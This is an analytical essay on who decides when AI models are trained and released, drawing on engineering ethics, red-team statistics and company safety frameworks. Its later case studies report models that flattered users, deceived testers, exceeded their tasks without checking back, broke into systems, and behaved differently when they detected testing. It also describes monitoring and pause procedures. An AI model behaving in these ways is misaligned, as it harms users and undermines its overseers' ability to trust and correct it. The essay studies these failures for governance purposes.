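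This code may not cover the people who build AI models, because it applies to anyone who claims to be a software engineer and many of them call themselves researchers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to tell applicants in *Join the team* that the boundary between engineering and research had dissolved, and it gave both groups the same job title. Its current recruiting page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, states that about half the technical staff had no previous experience in machine learning and about half have PhDs, while some never went to college. Anthropic is only one company, but people with such different educations do not share a discipline in Davis's sense. Davis (2002) argues in *Do the Professional Ethics of Chemists and Engineers Differ?* that even chemists and engineers have importantly different professional ethics, so he would probably not extend the engineers'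 code to AI researchers.

Nobody needs a license to train an AI model. NCEES, the council that writes licensing exams for American engineers, discontinued its software engineering exam after April 2019. Only 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings. Tech Monitor reported that the British Computer Society has called for licensing AI professionals. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, the legal scholar Sharma (2023) proposed that American lawmakers require licenses for AI engineers, with a board of AI engineers to write the rules and suspend violators.

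AI researchers still may not ignore public safety. McGinn (2023) argues in *Reflections on "Ethics"* that scientists and engineers alike must not cause harm, or an unreasonable risk of it, through their work, and must try to prevent such harm and warn the people at risk. They also owe their employers good work, but when the two conflict, McGinn presumes that avoiding harm comes first unless someone makes a compelling case otherwise. This is slightly weaker than the safety-paramount rule, but it applies regardless of a person's degree, license or professional code.

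McGinn also rejects an excuse that might tempt researchers, that somebody else decided to use what they built. Their work may have made that decision possible, and they may have given the person who made it a wrong description of the risk.

AI researchers therefore have the duty, but they lack much of the protection that Davis thinks a profession provides. A researcher who objects to a release today does so mostly as a private individual, and her employer can replace her. Sharma thinks a license would protect the researcher, because her employer could not easily find a licensed replacement willing to break the profession's rules. But the profession would first need rules that define when a model is too dangerous.

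### What does a passed safety test prove?

Engineers sometimes have to work without an accepted standard. Luegenbiehl and Davis note that Thiokol's use of O-rings was so new that Lund had no manual of safety specifications to consult. His engineers dealt with this by staying close to past experience. AI developers would find that hard to do because they usually build a new model to exceed the abilities of the last one.

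Sharma expects standards to develop anyway. She argues that doctors and lawyers also began with crude rules against the worst practices, and that AI developers already have some methods to build on. One is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A rule requiring red-teaming would be easy to write, but it would not settle how much a company may conclude when the testers find nothing.

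Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for a simple test. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a proportion p of the prompts it receives. The chance that it gets through n independent prompts without a harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. AdvBench, a widely cited set of test prompts, has 520, so the chance of a clean result depends on the true rate as follows:

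| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed for strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 921,028 |

"Strong evidence" here means enough to raise a hundredfold the odds that the true rate is half the one in the first column, rather than equal to it. A company would need this much if it began with even odds and thought releasing an unsafe model was a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. As in Rudner's argument, the company needs more evidence when the possible mistake is worse.

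A clean result is therefore good evidence that a model has no common failures, but almost no evidence that it has no rare ones. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 10,000 prompts would very probably pass the test. If it then answered ten million prompts a day, it would give a thousand harmful answers daily. That might be tolerable if the answers were rude, but not if they helped people make weapons.

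Better testing helps more than longer testing. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of experts who would get a harmful answer from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If they try and fail, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them if the harm rate were 1 in 1,000. But someone has to establish the 90% figure by trying the experts' methods on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur says that AI companies routinely build such models for comparison but almost never report how often their testers get harmful answers from them.

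These calculations assume that the test resembles real use, and it may not. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular tests were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of ordinary users' questions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that small changes in the wording of prompts can also alter the results, and that a test of what a model can do does not measure the risk it poses. Some problems may appear only in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

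Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, according to the press release for that report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Thiokol's engineers didn't have this problem, because rubber stiffens in the cold whether or not it is being tested.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst cases. To show how much testers can miss, it mentions a competition in which people found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

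Developers can show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that it is safe. One repeatable failure shows that the model can do something dangerous, but a model may pass any number of tests only because nobody found the right prompt. But even when testers find a dangerous ability, colleagues can argue that nobody will misuse it or that the safeguards will hold.

### Safety cases

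Developers increasingly combine such evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. They may argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that it has the ability but their safeguards are adequate. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists both kinds of claim and ties the first to "a stated evaluation regime". This qualification is sensible because a company's report that a model lacks a dangerous ability means only that the company's own tests did not find one.

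A person can approve a release without understanding its safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that people now write safety cases under time pressure and with AI's help, so a document can look coherent although nobody has thought it through. They propose that the decision-maker set out her own understanding in a short statement that others can challenge. She should be able to explain the argument, predict what would happen if circumstances changed, and revise her view when someone finds a flaw. She should also list what she does not understand and say whether it matters. Mason would have had to list how long a cold O-ring took to seal, which nobody knew.

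Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this kind of understanding but have not yet given them to anyone. Their proposal would make it harder for an executive to approve something she does not understand, but she would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

AI developers therefore have usable standards for common harms but rely mostly on judgment for rare and terrible ones. That judgment is technical, as it was with the O-rings, so technical staff should make it. However, they have no specification like Jane Johnson's to cite.

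### Four decisions

All four decisions below need some technical expertise and affect the company's finances, so Harris and colleagues' test classifies them mainly by the danger involved.

| Decision | What managers can point to | What brings in engineering standards | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Cost of computing, schedule, competitors | Some models may need safeguards while they are still in development | What the model will be able to do; whether staff could stop in time |
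| Using a model internally | Faster work, lower costs | The model's work may reach outsiders, or the model may act against its instructions | How often models do this; whether monitoring would catch it |
| Releasing it to the public | Revenue, customers, reputation | Users may cause or suffer harm | How often safeguards fail; how much the model adds to what criminals can already do |
| Publishing its weights | Wider use, goodwill, outside improvements | The company cannot recall the copies | Whether the model has a dangerous ability; whether similar weights are already public |

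**Starting a training run** looks most like a management decision, because the company is mainly committing money and computers. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the technical question is what the run will probably produce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy for models that reach, or that OpenAI expects to reach, "Critical" capability, its highest level of danger. These models need additional safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI releases them, and OpenAI is to halt development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. If the technical staff forecast such a model and the safeguards are not ready, starting the run would not be a proper management decision, however much the company had spent on computers, because it would force the staff into an unacceptable compromise.

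If the forecast were less alarming, managers could properly decide to start the training run, provided that staff could test the model partway through and stop the run. Whether to continue after a bad test result would be an engineering decision.

A company's internal use of an AI model may not be only its own business, because it can endanger people outside the company. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They examine the danger of scheming, in which an AI secretly works toward goals that its users did not give it. Only RobotCorp's staff would use the agent, but its code would control machines that could injure someone. If the staff discovered a problem, they would also have to deal with code already in robots that customers had bought.

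An AI company that uses a model to write code for its products, or to help build its next model, has a similar problem. But if a model only summarizes meetings and has no access to anything else, managers can decide whether it saves enough time. It is hard to decide whether a particular model could do harm with the access it has. RobotCorp would want to see the developer's safety case for the model before deciding, but Barrett and colleagues found that developers do not currently make such documents available to their customers.

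**Releasing a model to the public** is the closest of the four to a launch. Managers can properly set the price and release date, or choose between two versions that both meet the company's safety standard. They should not approve a version that doesn't meet it.

The hard case is a model that has passed its tests when some staff still want more testing. In a similar situation, NSPE's ethics board thought a company could reasonably refuse to test a consumer product further. That opinion is a poor guide where a failure could kill many people. A vague suspicion that a model might help someone start an epidemic probably justifies a month's delay, even though an equally vague suspicion that it might insult customers does not. However, a company can release a model to a few customers first, add safeguards later, or withdraw it, whereas NASA could do none of these once the boosters had ignited.

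**Publishing the weights** removes most of those options. People can download the weights, copy them, and change the model as they like. Sharma noted that users can get past safeguards fairly easily and retrain models to behave badly. A developer making a safety case for published weights therefore cannot rely heavily on safeguards, and has to argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the ability adds little to what people can already do. Tests that find no problems are weakest as evidence when the danger is rare.

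McGinn also thinks that serious and practically irreversible harm can be a reason not to proceed even when the expected benefits are larger. Publishing a model with a plausibly dangerous ability is therefore the clearest engineering decision of the four. But if the model is small and weak, or if equally able models are already free to download, refusing to publish it protects hardly anyone, and managers can weigh the benefits.

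### Where the comparison with a launch fails

NASA could have told the seven astronauts about the O-rings and asked whether they still wanted to fly. An AI company can warn its customers, but people harmed by a cyberattack or epidemic that its model helped cause may never have used the model or heard of the company. So almost everyone at risk belongs to the public as Luegenbiehl and Davis define it, and nobody can brief them all and ask for their consent.

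Delay can also harm people outside the company. Sharma warns that badly designed rules could hold back better cancer treatment and other benefits. Harris and colleagues' test does not obviously cover these benefits, since they are neither part of the company's well-being nor part of a minimum standard of safety. Managers may cite them sincerely, but they also have a commercial reason to exaggerate them. Knowing how a model works does not qualify engineers to weigh benefits to patients against risks to other people.

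A launch also has a clear beginning, and calling it off keeps the crew safe. An AI company that decides against releasing a model still has the model. Someone could steal the weights, or staff could give the model access to systems it can damage, so withholding it prevents only some of the harm. By the time the company decides about release, it may already have made riskier decisions about training and internal use without anyone treating them as a launch.

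The people who run AI companies are often researchers themselves. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both have long research careers. Thiokol's executives were engineers, so the two cases are more alike than they might seem. A technical background does make it easier for an executive to believe that his own technical opinion settles the matter.

Technical staff have commercial interests too. Anthropic offers employees equity, so a researcher who argues for delay may be arguing against her own financial interests. Thiokol had a vice president whose job was to speak for the engineers, but in a company where researchers and engineers share a title and the chief executive is one of them, nobody has that job unless the company assigns it to someone.

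## Who has the authority to train and release models at AI companies?

Most large AI developers state who approves training or release in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that also covers which dangers the company tests for and what safeguards it requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have one.

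The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta share a basic design in which technical staff test the model, they or a safety committee makes a recommendation, and senior people decide. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that he did not object in principle to this kind of arrangement.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three AI abilities that could cause severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model at the "High" level would make existing dangers much worse, and a model at the "Critical" level could create a danger with no precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches the High level for weapons or cyberattacks.

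Before OpenAI releases a model, staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group decides whether the model seems to have crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

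OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He or his designate also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. OpenAI says its leadership can decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the leadership's decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

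This gives the group much less power than NASA's technical authorities, who can withhold their approval. The group's members also depend on the person they advise for reappointment. But the framework makes disputes less likely to go unnoticed, because OpenAI records the group's reasoning and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive details.

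Executives also have a lot of room to interpret the standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published by AI Lab Watch, objects that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is as vague as Harris and colleagues' "unacceptable". At OpenAI, though, it is clear that the advisory group applies the standard first, and then the chief executive does.

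OpenAI's framework mainly covers releases, but it also covers some AI agents that only the company's staff will use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will pose a severe risk before release, it will assess the model partway through training. It must have safeguards in place before developing a Critical model. The framework doesn't require anyone to approve an ordinary training run.

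### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic gives one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, formal responsibility for its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and one of the company's founders, took the job in 2024. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, staff reported on a model's abilities and safeguards to the officer and the chief executive, who decided together whether to go ahead. Before deploying a model, they had to inform the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, of their decision.

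Like Lund's job at Thiokol, the officer's job puts someone with technical knowledge among the people who decide. If he and the chief executive had to agree, he had something close to a veto. But he was also a founder with a large financial stake in the company, so he was hardly an independent check on it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July, describes its governance commitments as similar in purpose to the earlier ones. The main new document is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic must explain why the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying its models. These reports also cover the danger that a model used inside the company might sabotage its work.

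Some decisions need approval from outside management. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organization, Anthropic's board and the trust must both approve going ahead when the company's reason for doing so depends partly on marginal risk, meaning how much its model adds to the danger from other companies' models.

When Anthropic (2026) appointed the economist Ben Bernanke as a trustee, it explained that the trustees are independent of its managers and investors and own no shares in the company. They would therefore lose no money on shares if a release were late. But Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, is unlikely to know whether a test for dangerous biology is any good, and the company he is supposed to check also briefs him. Anthropic (2026) partly addressed this in April, when it let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports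 and approve the reviewers.

A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a discussion of the original 2023 policy, predicted that the trust would not be a meaningful check in practice. The same commenter thought that because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors could legally dismiss the chief executive for the public's benefit, even at great cost to shareholders, if they had used a reasonable process. The trust has since gained powers that the commenter could not have considered, but being able to refuse approval does not show that the trustees would do so.

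### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google DeepMind's rule is stricter in one respect, because a committee must approve a release rather than advise on it. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary of the policy, explains that staff must write a safety case for any model that reaches a critical level of capability, and that an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the case before general release. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had extended these reviews to large internal rollouts of some models.

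How much this protects anyone depends on who sits on the committee. An early 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gave examples of committees, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and a compliance council at Google. If the members are mostly executives, they are approving their own company's plans. The company added a governance section to the framework in version 3.1 (April 2026). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review, calls the section "thin" and finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

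Microsoft and Meta both published frameworks in February 2025. At Microsoft, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision after staff send them a recommendation. Staff have to argue in the recommendation that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and the officers also have to judge whether the tests were a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do. Microsoft promised to pause development if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce.

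At Meta, a leadership team reviews the evidence and can approve a model's release, ask for more tests, or require more safeguards. Meta promised not to release a model at its "high" risk level until it had reduced that risk, and to stop developing a model at the "critical" level.

| | Who tests and recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse or block it | What the rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
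| OpenAI | Staff test; the Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive or a designate | Board | Release, some internal use, and development of Critical models |
| Anthropic | Staff; outsiders review some Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 rules | Board and trust, when the case depends on marginal risk | Training, internal use and release, through Risk Reports |
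| Google DeepMind | Staff write a safety case | A corporate governance body | No outside body | Release and some large internal rollouts |
| Microsoft | Staff | Executive officers or delegates | The board has general oversight | Release; development if a risk cannot be reduced |
| Meta | Staff and invited experts | A leadership team | The framework names nobody | Release; development at the critical level |

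### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy implicitly required it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. Until February 2026, the company was committed to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It then rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting the stricter, industry-wide standards alone.

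Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The old promise to pause at a threshold had also become difficult to apply, and it meant less when nobody could tell whether a model had reached the threshold. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Its assessments had become more subjective than it liked.

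Anthropic's argument starts from the same prisoner's dilemma as Davis's defense of engineering codes, which depends on other engineers following the codes too. Anthropic does not expect its competitors to meet the stricter standards, so it promises to try to meet those standards only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This reasoning is consistent, but every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, none will pause.

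OpenAI had reserved a narrower right of this kind in 2025. It can lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep stronger safeguards than the competitor.

Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. This resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a broader assessment of the company, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture but thinks it is probably still inadequate.

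Anthropic said explicitly in an April update that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its commitment to safe scaling has not changed and that its safeguards prevent the kind of behavior that might require a pause.

But permission to pause helps an objecting researcher less than a duty to pause does. Under the old policy she could point to a threshold and a missing safeguard, much as Jane Johnson could point to the specification for her valve. Now she may have to persuade executives that the risks outweigh the benefits. Weighing the two is closer to how managers decide, although Anthropic is supposed to consider benefits to the world and not its own profits. The approval rule for marginal risk makes up for some of the loss, since the executives cannot rely on their competitors'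 carelessness without convincing the board and the trust.

### Who can stop a training run?

OpenAI has moved some authority in the other direction. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Afterward, in August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and adopted a new procedure for stopping individual runs.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company uses automated monitors to watch the training and testing of capable models that can use tools. If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored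 models use.

This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It also means a quiet employee like Russell doesn't have to object first, because the alarm comes from a machine and the default is to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the teams must pause immediately and does not mention asking an executive.

Under this procedure, the teams can act only on what the monitors detect, and the research team, which may badly want its run to finish, helps decide whether an alarm was false. OpenAI did not explain who may restart a paused run. Stopping one run for a security violation is also much easier than telling the chief executive that the company should not train the model at all.

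OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of it dates from 2023 and no longer suits the systems the company is building. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company was still writing the framework that would make this a rule.

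There is some doubt about who does OpenAI's testing, which matters because the Safety Advisory Group depends on other people's reports. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced that METR and three other outside organizations would also evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

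### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to describe the internal governance that puts it into practice. Normally every three months, they must give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

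A company can break the law by breaking its own published rules, but it still writes those rules. For example, OpenAI's framework allows its chief executive to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, so doing so would not violate the framework.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. The framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with California's law and another, in Ireland, responsible for compliance in Europe. The Irish company's board oversees these risks for EU purposes. But the framework still relies on the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment.

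The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it.

The code goes further than California's law in assigning responsibility. Signatories must assign people to oversee the risks, to manage them, to support and monitor that work, and to provide independent assurance that it is adequate. A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the model's systemic risks acceptable. The code separates the people who run a project from those who check it, as the *Columbia* board wanted NASA to do, but it does not give the checkers a veto.

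New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to name senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

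### Can an employee refuse?

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the authorities or a manager that it has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

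Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously, and must pass the reports to their officers and directors at least every quarter. Senior people could then hear objections that would otherwise never reach them, although a quarterly report may arrive long after a release. A researcher whose job has nothing to do with these risks must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

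The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's labor law. The companies also have their own reporting channels. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation of the company's Preparedness Framework, and in March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded policy against retaliation, which lets staff ask informally whether something might break its rules.

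None of these AI laws gives technical staff a right to refuse to train or release a model. Older labor laws come closest. California forbids employers to punish someone for refusing to take part in an activity that would break the law. New York also protects employees who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A New York engineer who refused to work on a release might be able to rely on this protection, but she would have to show that the danger was specific, which is difficult when it depends on what strangers might do with the model.

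Even then the law would protect only her job, because her employer could still give the work to a colleague.

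## What do recent release decisions show about who has the last word?

Executives at most large AI companies have the formal authority to overrule their technical staff. It is harder to find out how often they do, because a release shows who has the last word only if people disagreed about it. Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed enough about a few decisions to show who raised a concern and what the company did next, though they rarely name the person who decided.

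### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. A week later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such behavior could affect users' mental health.

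Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model in areas such as math, coding and personality. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to the old and new versions. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". The automated tests and the users' reactions looked good, but some of the staff thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Nobody identified the problem as flattery, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

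OpenAI trusted the measurements over the testers' unease and released the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, so staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI later described the release as "the wrong call".

Like OpenAI's testers, Boisjoly could not quantify his concern about the O-rings in 1986. The lack of numbers counted against the people who wanted to wait, but not against those who wanted to launch. OpenAI had a better excuse than Thiokol's executives because its numbers favored release and its testers could not say what was wrong, whereas Boisjoly could explain exactly how a cold O-ring might fail.

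But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. It also counted thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just begun training the model on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to score well.

OpenAI reports that some testers felt uneasy, but not that any of them advised against the release. The disagreement may therefore have been milder than some commentators suggested when they concluded that OpenAI had overruled its experts. Willison (2025) thought overruling them was the company's biggest mistake, and ISPR's *Perils of presence*, a reposted article by a daily ChatGPT user, reached much the same conclusion.

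The testers also had no rule to support them. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do, so an update that changed the model's personality could pass them all. Similarly, a manager in Davis's study approved a part for pleasure boats because he did not think its failure would endanger anyone.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on "qualitative signals" even when the measurements look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions.

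This gives uneasy testers something to cite but not a veto, since someone still has to decide whether their unease is serious enough. Not having a veto may be reasonable, because people who spend days talking to a model will probably find something odd about most versions, just as some engineer objected before each of Hans Mark's launches. OpenAI's account does not include how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble, so outsiders can't tell how reliably a vague objection predicts trouble.

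The company could also withdraw its update within about five days, though this would not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. Being able to withdraw the update makes it easier to defend releasing it on incomplete evidence.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Sixteen months after making those promises, OpenAI stopped a release because of a model's behavior. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had come out earlier that month. People expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

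*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), it had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorized task and how it reported what it had done. The two faults are more dangerous together, because people can often repair the damage when a model exceeds its instructions and admits it, but not when it hides what it did.

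In 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. By September 2026, poor results could stop a launch. But the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra had measurements to support them, so their success does not show whether OpenAI would keep its promise to stop a launch when staff have only a bad feeling about it.

News reports attributed the decision to the company and named no individual. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or his designate has the final say, but the reports do not mention what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether any executive wanted to go ahead. The researchers may have had to fight for the decision, or everyone may have agreed as soon as they saw the scores. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted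 roll out*, but added that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made".

Cancelling the launch carried commercial risks. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's DevDay event and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He expected people to dismiss the announcement as a bid for attention, but pointed out that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk about safety.

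Going ahead also carried risks. On Friday 25 September, three days before it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had acted in unexpected ways while searching US government websites that summer. Hours later, it paused the training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that agents had found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked to.

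OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. This pause was its second in three months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the first followed the break-in at Hugging Face, after which OpenAI also moved resources into safety.

After that week, a manager who cared only about OpenAI's reputation might also have refused to release a model that was more likely to exceed its instructions. Thiokol's engineers had asked their managers to disappoint an important customer, whereas OpenAI's managers had commercial reasons both to grant and to refuse what their researchers asked. The researchers' success is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the company had much more to gain from a release.

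It is also unclear how strict OpenAI's standard was. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, made unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Jackson quotes the institute's finding that the model created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real.

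If OpenAI required each model only to be no worse than the last, every release would set the standard for the next, as each eroded O-ring did at Thiokol. The reported reasons compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, so they do not show whether OpenAI also applied a fixed limit. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults.

### Claude Mythos Preview

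In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its policy would have let it sell more widely. It explained why in the system card, a document about the model and its tests. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of its behavior before letting staff use it widely. The review was successful, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

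Testers found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Criminals could use this ability as easily as defenders. Anthropic therefore released the model only to a few partners for cyber defense. They included Amazon's cloud computing business, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

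Anthropic says in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Its assessment under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, with no heading for hacking, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Somebody at Anthropic decided that meeting the written standard was not enough, as Jane Johnson might have if her specification had been too lax for a valve holding back poisonous gas. The company does not say who made that decision or whether anyone argued for a wider release.

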